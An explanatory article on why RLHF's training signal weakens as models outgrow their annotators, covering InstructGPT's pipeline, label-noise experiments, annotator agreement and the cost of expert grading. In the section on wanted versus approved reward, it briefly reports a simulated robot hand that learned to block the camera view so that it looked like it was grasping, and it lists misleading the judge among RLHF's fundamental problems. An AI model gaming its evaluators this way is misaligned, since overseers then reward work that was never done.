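# Why the training signal from human feedback (RLHF) degrades as models exceed their annotators' expertise

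## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. A language model writes several answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. A second model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answers people would pick. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly. RLHF is attractive because developers don't have to write down what makes an answer good. Nobody knows how to do that for much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or funny jokes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a response to such hard-to-specify problems.

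Annotators, who may be crowd workers or specialists, are paid to judge model outputs. RLHF assumes that they can recognise the better of two answers even when they could not have written either. That seems safe for a holiday itinerary. For a long proof or a treatment plan, it holds only if the annotator knows enough mathematics or medicine, and fewer people know enough as models get stronger.

### InstructGPT, stage by stage

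The standard example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure in unusual detail. The procedure is no longer current, but later ones are easiest to understand as changes to it.

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. To train it to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The screening test for these contractors mainly measured sensitivity to harmful content and agreement with the researchers' own rankings, and did not test subject knowledge.

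The contractors first wrote the answers they would want to see for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and all the later steps build on the model it produces.

Next, for each of about 33,000 further prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, each a judgement of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, so the whole set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million before OpenAI dropped the ties. This count overstates how much information the contractors provided, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the model trained on them overfitted within a single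 pass over the data.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, and the researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs (leaving ties aside), so 73% is a little under halfway between chance and full agreement. To save money, OpenAI paid only one contractor for most comparisons, so most of the disagreement doesn't appear in the training data.

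OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would score an output. The reward model was a smaller version of GPT-3 with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In a test of this design, reward models predicted the choices of annotators from their own training group 72.4% of the time and those of an unfamiliar group 69.6% of the time. They could predict an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator could.

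The last step was reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model in training, wrote a response to one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This happened 256,000 times, and no person read the responses during the process. The annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

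### One comparison, with numbers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison as its running example. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model's answer (A) named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and advised checking a recent source. Another model's answer (B) was "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred A.

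The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, numbers that represent the quality of each answer to this prompt, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The sigmoid function σ converts the difference between the rewards into a probability between 0 and 1, which is one half when the rewards are equal. Because the probability depends only on this difference, adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it, so we can't tell from comparisons whether two answers are both good or both bad.

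Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a half-trained reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person picks A. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here θ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, x for the prompt, y_w for the output that won the comparison and y_l for the one that lost. The reward model gives output y the reward r_θ(x, y) for prompt x. E is an average over the dataset of human comparisons, log is the natural logarithm, and K is again the number of outputs in a ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine outputs from outweighing a prompt with four.

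Two outputs make one pair, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the user picked the Zuma answer, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training would have pulled the rewards the other way. The strength of the pull is one minus the probability that the model gave to the user's choice, so it would have more than doubled, from 0.31 to 0.69. The user's choice is the only evidence in the formula, so the loss does not depend on who was actually president.

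The policy then trains to make this second quantity large:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_φ(x′) ]

φ stands for the policy's parameters, and π_φ(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y in response to x. π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability under the supervised model that it started from. The first average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. The logarithm measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β, which OpenAI set at 0.02, is the price of drifting. In the last term x′ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. Its weight γ was 27.8 in the main version and zero in a simpler one, and its job was to stop the policy from getting worse at older benchmarks.

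Suppose answer A is 40 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and training has already made each token 1.5 times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is then 0.02 × 40 × log 1.5, or 0.32. That leaves A with a reward of 0.88, against 0.40 for B with no drift at all, so the policy keeps moving towards A. If γ is zero and training runs all the way to the optimum, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of e^(0.8/0.02), or e^40, which is an eighteen-digit number. Real training stops far short of that, but it moves in the same direction, turning a preference that the reward model put at 69 to 31 into something close to a rule. The penalty keeps the policy near sensible text but doesn't correct a wrong ordering. If the two rewards were swapped, the same arithmetic would favour Zuma.

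### Wanted, approved, predicted

The word "reward" is used for three quantities that can differ. The first is what is truly wanted from the answer, such as correctness. The second is what the annotator approves, given their knowledge, instructions and time. The third is the reward model's prediction of that approval, which is the only one used to train the policy.

More comparisons or a larger reward model can narrow the gap between the reward model's predictions and the annotators' approval, although a policy trained hard enough will find outputs unlike any the annotators saw, where the predictions are least accurate. More labels from the same annotators won't narrow the gap between what they approve of and what is actually wanted, because the new labels reproduce it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example from robotics in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement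 Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping in the images.

When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were part of the cause. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, which may have led the contractors to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn that preference. The contractors knew what happens to the pumpkin, so the error did not come from a lack of expertise.

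Measuring this gap requires a gold label, the best available estimate of the correct answer, which comes from a slower or stronger method than the annotator's. Annotator accuracy is the share of judgements that match the gold label. The 73% from InstructGPT measures agreement, which is weak evidence of accuracy because annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

### Where the judgements can run short

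The first bottleneck is the number of judgements a developer can collect with the available money, time and people. A more capable model may reduce that number, because longer and harder outputs take more hours to judge and fewer people are qualified to judge them. Old labels can't make up the shortfall. Lambert, in the textbook's chapter on preference data, explains that comparisons are most useful when they concern the current model's own outputs, so each new model needs a fresh batch. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and buyers must book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead.

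*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, gives two reasons to expect annotators to become less accurate on work they could not have produced or cannot fully check. Tasks may become too complex for even experts to label reliably, and a model that surpasses the experts may make errors they cannot see. In 2022, OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. That is sensible while such items are rare, but once they are the model's main work, skipping them leaves its most important outputs unlabelled.

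Agreement between annotators is how often, or how strongly, they give the same judgement of the same output. When one of two answers is plainly wrong, nearly everyone chooses the other. A stronger model makes fewer plain mistakes, so the choice between its answers may depend only on emphasis, taste, or a question on which the profession is split. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers with almost the same content to show how noisy a choice between them is.

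Any of these predictions could turn out false. A better model might, for example, explain its work so clearly that judging it gets easier. Easing one bottleneck can also make another worse. Having three annotators judge every comparison would show where they disagree, but the same number of judgements would cover only a third as many comparisons.

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They count careless mistakes as tractable, because developers can pay and manage annotators better. They also count hiding part of the scene from annotators, as with the robot hand, as tractable. Their fundamental problems include the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, the difficulty of judging hard tasks, the possibility of misleading the judge, and the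 attempt to fit one reward function to many different people. Each of the three bottlenecks is therefore at least partly fundamental.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the reasons for it are mostly arguments from principle, such as that human cognitive capacity is limited and that richer annotations take more effort. These arguments show that a limit exists, but not how large it is or when it starts to matter. OpenAI's 40 contractors faced the same trade-off between cost and quality, and RLHF worked anyway. The survey also acknowledges that the difficulty of representing many people with one reward is a limitation of AI alignment in general, and it calls the distinction soft. Only measurement can settle whether these limits become more severe as models become more capable.

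### What human preferences still do in 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer instead of an annotator. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method because every training prompt allowed such a check, which avoided the need for a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, preference tuning works well for taste but poorly for correctness, and developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work.

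Developers still train models on learned preferences when no program can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used automatic verifiers for checkable tasks and a reward model trained on curated preference pairs for the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with a stage of RLHF that involved no new human labels. An existing open reward model scored the policy's responses to 75,815 prompts from an older public dataset, so any human judgement in that stage came indirectly, through the reward model.

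The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook accordingly treats RLHF as one part of a larger process, used largely for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Legal memos, medical advice and research plans fall awkwardly between matters of style and tasks a program can check, because their correctness matters a great deal but no program can establish it. Developers have begun to use written grading criteria and AI judges for this work. Lambert reports that no one outside the companies that train the latest models knows how much of the preference data still comes from people.

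## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Annotators make mistakes, and the reward model learns from them. One way to measure the harm is to deliberately corrupt part of a set of comparisons and train on the result. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* with four public datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. HH-RLHF contains human judgements of an assistant's replies, LMSYS contains votes from a website where users compare chatbots, and SafeRLHF concerns safety. In UltraFeedback, an AI model supplied the judgements.

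### Flipping labels on purpose

The researchers swapped the winner and the loser in a chosen share of the comparisons. They trained reward models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on this data, then tested them on held-out comparisons and on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Accuracy changed little until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. At 30%, models kept 92–95% of their best accuracy when trained on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, 85–94% on SafeRLHF, and 79–93% on HH-RLHF.

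These percentages understate how much the models lost, because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. A hypothetical model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 95% of it ends at 66.5%, losing about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, as a 7-billion-parameter model did on HH-RLHF, it ends at about 55% and loses about three quarters of that advantage. Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant", which seems too strong for HH-RLHF.

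The models did become less confident as the flip rate rose, giving the winning answer a probability closer to 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 with no labels flipped to 0.086 with 30% flipped. A smaller gap means better calibration, but not necessarily a better reward model, because a model that gave every answer a 50% chance would have no gap and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

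The Bradley-Terry model explains why accuracy survives while confidence falls. Let q be the probability that answer A beats answer B under the original labels, and let ε be the share of labels flipped at random. The probability that A wins in the spoiled data is

q′ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(q − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, q′ lies on the same side of one half as q, so a model with enough data still ranks A and B correctly, but by a smaller margin. With 30% flips, a 90% favourite becomes a 66% favourite, and the difference between the two rewards falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Accuracy doesn't measure this loss because it depends only on which reward is higher. The loss still affects policy training, where a smaller difference in reward carries less weight against the penalty for drifting.

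In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured accuracy and reward margin on HH-RLHF, using reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The smaller model's average reward margin had already halved when 16% of the labels were flipped, while the larger model's halved at 33%.

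Wu then used the reward models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on unflipped labels as the reference to judge the picks. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, yet the scores the flipped-label model gave them kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length, so the model relied on a crude cue when the labels carried no information.

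### The arithmetic of random error

Random errors are mistakes unrelated to the content judged. They tend to cancel over many labels, and the question is how many. Suppose answers that cite a source are slightly better on average, so that a perfect judge picks the citing answer in 55% of comparisons. An annotator who is right with probability p picks it with probability

0.55p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.05(2p − 1)

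The reward model can learn only from the excess over one half, and wrong labels multiply that excess by 2p − 1. The chance variation in a share measured over n comparisons has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, whatever p is. For the excess to be two standard deviations above zero, n must be 400/(2p − 1)². A perfect judge therefore needs 400 labels, and the number is 4 times as large at p = 0.75, 25 times at 0.6 and 100 times at 0.55.

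Developers seldom know p, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. If the annotators err independently and all items are equally hard, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = ½[1 + (2p − 1)²]

The 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors then implies that p is about 0.84, and that training needed a little over twice as many labels as it would have with perfect judges. Wu's 50 online participants agreed with HH-RLHF's stored labels only 56% of the time. If the participants and the stored labels were equally accurate, each was right about 67% of the time.

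A common remedy for wrong labels is to collect several labels for each comparison and take the majority. If three independent annotators are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Annotator accuracy | Labels needed in the example | Two annotators agree | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.84 | 865 | 73% | 93% |
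| 0.75 | 1,600 | 62.5% | 84% |
| 0.60 | 10,000 | 52% | 64.8% |
| 0.55 | 40,000 | 50.5% | 57% |
| 0.40 | no number is enough | 52% | 35.2% |

Majority voting makes labels more accurate if each annotator is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less often than that. With 25 independent annotators, the majority is right 85% of the time when each annotator is right 60% of the time, but only 15% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Two annotators agree 52% of the time in both cases, so a developer can't use the agreement rate to determine which case applies.

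Voting also wastes a little information when errors are random. At p = 0.6, three votes on one comparison provide about as much information as 2.2 single labels on separate comparisons. OpenAI was therefore right to pay for one label per comparison, provided that its contractors' errors were random.

Some training methods correct for a known error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one whose formula divides by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate. This equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a label is correct. The division restores the size of the signal but magnifies random variation by the same factor, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. When half the labels are wrong, the formula divides by zero.

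Estimates of the real error rate differ widely. The same guide puts most annotation noise at 5–20%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite 19–37% for crowd workers on one benchmark, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF. At a 5% error rate, training takes 1.2 times as many labels as it would with perfect judges, and at 39% it takes about 20 times as many.

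### Why some simulations find far more damage

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences often warn that a label error rate of even 10% is too high. The warning goes back to *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two leading algorithms often performed poorly when trained on its answers. An earlier study of video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that error rates of 5–10% did little harm in most games but serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

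Much of the difference depends on how many labels are available. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to press a button, using a method that filters out suspicious labels. With 10,000 comparisons, the arm succeeded in 99.9% of trials when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in 38.8% when 30% were wrong. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the success rate at 30% errors to 80%. A simulated walking task had only 500 comparisons.

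The language datasets are much larger than reward model training requires. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, so the dataset was 4 to 10 times larger than it needed to be for that accuracy. Flipping 30% of labels multiplies the number needed by 6.25, which a surplus of that size can roughly make up for. The surplus doesn't fully explain the results, since HH-RLHF had a large one and its reward model still got worse by the most. Shen and colleagues suspect that its labels were already noisier than those in the other datasets. Flips add to existing errors. If annotators are right 84% of the time and 30% of their labels are flipped, only 64% of the resulting labels are correct.

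Robots also learn in a loop, where the learned reward determines what the robot does next and annotators then compare those behaviours, so an early error affects the later data. Cheng and colleagues observed that a reward learned from wrong labels could erase skills the robot had acquired before any feedback. A language reward model usually trains once on a fixed dataset, starting from a model already pretrained on a large amount of text.

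Gao and colleagues tested policies instead of reward models. They trained a language model directly on comparisons, some of them mislabeled, and measured how often its answers beat those of the model it started from, as scored by a much larger reward model. Below 30% errors, each further 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. This matches the arithmetic, since the number of labels needed quadruples between 30% and 40% errors and again between 40% and 45%. Even at 45% errors, training still improved the model on balance.

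Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.757 on RewardBench with "50% corruption", against 0.843 with clean data. Half of the labels in the corrupted data were arbitrary, not reversed. An arbitrary choice between two answers is right half the time, so the true error rate was closer to 25%.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the comparisons, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margin or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the signal mostly intact, while reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments that flip labels uniformly probably understate the harm of real errors.

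Errors that follow a pattern are also harder to filter out. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tied the simulated teacher's mistakes to features of the behaviour, such as how similar two movements were. In most settings, the filter from *RIME* did worse than methods with no filter. The filter flags labels that contradict the model's predictions, which works when mistakes are scattered. If the mistakes form a pattern, the model learns to predict them, so the filter no longer flags them.

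### When annotators make the same mistake

Systematic errors do damage when they make one kind of answer look better than it is to most annotators. Shifting the raters' whole scale is also a systematic error, but in *Beyond Binary Preferences* it hardly affected the reward model, because a comparison depends on the difference between two ratings.

Imagine 100 comparisons of medical answers. In 70 of them any careful reader can spot the worse answer, and each annotator does so 90% of the time. In the other 30, the worse answer is fluent and contains a dosage error that only a specialist would notice, so each annotator prefers it 90% of the time. Two annotators agree on 82% of all comparisons, which is better than OpenAI's contractors managed. The agreement formula turns this into an accuracy of 90%, but the true figure is 66%. A majority of three gets 69% right, and no number of votes can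 get past 70%. A reward model trained on these labels learns, with growing confidence, that fluent answers with dosage errors are good. (What a policy does with such a lesson is a further problem.)

The formula can also be wrong when annotators share no mistakes. Suppose 46% of comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the rest are so hard that everyone guesses. Agreement is again 73%, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 84%, but actual accuracy is only 73%. Labels on the hard comparisons are right 50% of the time, so they carry no information. If a model's progress turns easy comparisons into hard ones, the number of these labels grows, but the average doesn't show them separately.

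The flipping experiments can't detect errors that annotators share, because they treat the original labels as correct. When the annotators of the training data and the test data make the same mistakes, a reward model that learns those mistakes scores higher on the test.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, although some are much better than others. If errors are independent and each annotator's accuracy p is known, the best weight for a vote is log(p/(1 − p)). One annotator who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five opposing annotators who are each right 60% of the time.

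In practice nobody knows how accurate each annotator is, so the methods estimate this from the labels. Dawid and Skene's 1979 procedure estimates the true answers, scores each annotator against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preference data. It also reduces the influence of comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree, so a 3–2 split counts for less than a unanimous vote. The method assumes that every comparison has a true preference, which is doubtful where experts differ for good reasons.

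Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while the model trains. They treat each label as a mixture:

P(label = y) = β · P_model(y) + (1 − β)/K

Here β is the annotator's estimated expertise, K is the number of possible labels, and the last term represents a random guess. Labels from an annotator with a low β barely affect the model. This works even when each item has only one label, so voting is impossible. On three text-classification datasets with real crowd workers, the method beat the strongest of the alternatives, which included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's procedure, by 2.9 points on average. The test conditions were somewhat favourable, because the researchers built their training pools from the best and worst annotators and left out the middle. The annotators were also classifying text rather than comparing answers.

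None of these methods removes shared errors. They rate annotators by their agreement with other annotators or with the model trained on their labels, so they rate people who all miss the same dosage error as reliable and the specialist who catches it as poor. The labels alone can't establish who is right, because they are exactly as probable if we replace every annotator's accuracy p with 1 − p and reverse every true answer. Only an outside assumption, usually that most annotators are better than chance, rules out the reversed version. Ghiasvand and colleagues' method did handle simulated predictable errors, but each simulated annotator had a separate pattern of mistakes. Gold labels on even a small sample would help more, because they would show which group is right.

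### The case that noise averages out

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers the best defence of noisy labels. It proves that when the policy may drift a distance K from its starting point, the improvement available from M comparisons grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The upper limit is the same for perfect and noisy labels, and with enough comparisons and enough room to drift, noisy labels can support nearly as much improvement as perfect ones. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the annotator for smaller ones, and the law held for both noisy and clean labels.

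Because of the logarithm, a developer whose annotators are struggling appears to lose little. Suppose a third of 300,000 labels are wrong. By the earlier arithmetic, the full set is worth one ninth as many perfect labels, or about 33,000, but the square root of log M falls by only 9%. This effect may also partly explain why a strong model can outperform the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data.

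Because of the same logarithm, buying more labels brings little improvement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set gained almost nothing, whereas adding curated data brought steady gains. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF could outscore one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF on RewardBench.

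The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes labels are independent of one another once the quality of the answers is fixed, and that the better answer is always more likely to win than to lose. The simulated annotators met both conditions by design. They made many mistakes on close pairs, but no type of flaw fooled them consistently. Annotators who simply find the answers too hard to judge may still meet the conditions, but their accuracy falls towards one half and the developer needs more labels. If annotators reliably mistake a type of flaw for quality, their accuracy on answers with that flaw is below one half, and collecting more labels strengthens the wrong ordering.

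## Grading professional work at an hour per comparison

More labels can make up for less accurate ones, provided that someone has the time to produce them. OpenAI measured how long labeling takes for professional work when it built GDPval, a test published in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how professionals compared AI models' work with that of a human colleague. These graders did the same job as RLHF annotators, although OpenAI used their comparisons to evaluate models rather than to train them.

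### What the graders had to read

OpenAI started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It chose 44 occupations, taking those in each sector with the highest total wages among jobs done mostly on a computer. Professionals then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files (up to 38), and the work product the professional made in response. Industrial engineers, for example, contributed redesign tasks with detailed, measured drawings.

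GDPval's task writers had to be experts, unlike InstructGPT's contractors. They needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten.

For a subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI recruited more people from each occupation as graders. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled work products, then ranked the work products and wrote a detailed justification. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, which gave nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model.

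The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised a model could have let their opinion of it affect the ranking, which would be a systematic error.

A comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, which costs $86 at the median wage for the occupation. A professional took 404 minutes to do the task, so judging took about a quarter as long as doing. At one hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for a single model add up to nearly a year of full-time work for one person.

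Models work far faster than anyone can check them. GPT-5 finished these tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals did. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that this speed-up falls to 1.12 times when a professional reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough. Even if nobody had to redo the work, the speed-up would be less than 3.6 times, because reading GPT-5's output would still take 109 minutes. A developer collecting labels has the same problem, since the policy can write thousands of reports overnight, but each one still takes an expert an hour or more to judge.

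### How far the experts agreed

OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was one minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win counted as half agreement. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. The half credit raises this figure a little, which makes it look closer to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. Two graders who picked win, tie or loss at random would agree 56% of the time.

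OpenAI also asked other experts to review the cases GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better, and in about 29%, the expert judged it bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

Agreement was lower for more capable models. Experts may find good work harder to judge, but part of the drop comes from how often each model wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, beat the human only 12.5% of the time. Two graders who independently picked GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For a model that wins half its comparisons, random picks at the matching rate would agree only 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues give both explanations, that weaker models' work is easier to tell apart from a human's and that graders choose it less often, but their averages don't separate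 the two. RLHF usually compares two outputs from the same model, so neither is favoured in advance and agreement is probably closer to the lower figures.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to build a model judge, an AI model that grades other models' outputs. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, 5 points less than they agreed with one another. If chance agreement is about 50%, the experts were 21 points above chance and the judge was 16 points above it, so the judge lost about a quarter of the useful signal. It also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. The judge was therefore less reliable on the newest models, for which a developer would most want cheap labels. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

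An expert's verdict can also depend on things a non-expert could judge. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Instructing it to check its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points. The ranking alone doesn't show whether a report lost because of its layout or a wrong tax calculation. The graders' written justifications do, but a reward model like InstructGPT's doesn't use them.

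### Where the scores stand in late 2026

In the original test, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 that April. Later announcements left out this figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists a related score, GDPval-AA, as an Elo rating, which ranks models by their results against one another. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748. The announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval result, as EconoTimes (2026) noted. OpenAI was still using the test in December, when its economists studied the growth in business use of its models using GDPval gains in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026).

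Experts can still find plenty wrong with the newest models' work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried these two models and four others on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and that none met Epoch's standard for employees. On a harder test covering fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

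In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. If that pattern continues, the outputs a model could still learn the most from will also take the longest to check.

### What a fixed budget buys

A simple formula gives the number of comparisons that a developer can afford:

N = B / (w × t × k)

B is the budget, w is the annotator's hourly pay, t is the hours per label, and k is the number of annotators who judge each comparison. The table applies this formula to a budget of $10 million. Its figures are illustrative, except that the GDPval row uses the time OpenAI measured for a first grading and the cost OpenAI estimated.

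| What the annotator judges | Hourly pay | Time per label | Annotators per item | Comparisons for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short chatbot answers | $20 | 3 minutes | 3 | 3.3 million |
| Two professional reports | $100 | 1 hour | 3 | 33,000 |
| Two professional reports | $100 | 1 hour | 1 | 100,000 |
| A GDPval task, first grading | $47 | 109 minutes | 3 | 39,000 |
| The results of a long project | $200 | 8 hours | 3 | 2,100 |

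The number of comparisons falls by a factor of 100 between the first two rows. Longer reading time accounts for a factor of 20 and higher pay for a factor of 5. The GDPval row probably overstates the number of comparisons, because it uses the median pay for each occupation, but OpenAI picked unusually experienced people.

More capable models tend to raise the cost of each comparison. Longer outputs raise t, and a shortage of qualified judges should raise w. If experts disagree more often, a developer may also want a larger k. The budget must also cover new labels as the policy changes. If a developer retrains its reward model five times, the 33,000 shrinks to under 7,000 per round.

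Whether 33,000 comparisons are too few depends on how varied the tasks are. Shen and colleagues' results on HH-RLHF suggest that 33,000 would be enough for one kind of conversation. Divided among GDPval's 44 occupations, they come to about 760 each. Lessons from one occupation will partly carry over to others, since a clear summary is useful to both a nurse and a lawyer, but knowing how to spot a badly drafted contract clause doesn't help with reading a patient's chart.

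### The market for experts

AI developers have responded by spending much more. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires professionals such as lawyers and doctors to assess and improve models. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, but hourly pay is hard to infer because this is gig work and a contractor may work one hour a day or eight.

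Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year. About two thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which would be about $3.7 million a day at that rate, so the two reports roughly agree. If a developer buys comparisons through such a company, a third of its budget doesn't go to annotators, and it gets about 22,000 comparisons instead of the 33,000.

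At this scale, money looks like less of a constraint than the formula suggests. The $10 million budget equals two and a half days of Mercor's payments to contractors. At $100 an hour, one day of those payments would cover 13,000 hour-long comparisons with three annotators each, though some of the money actually pays for other work, such as writing test tasks. Mercor also has several competitors, including Scale AI and Surge AI.

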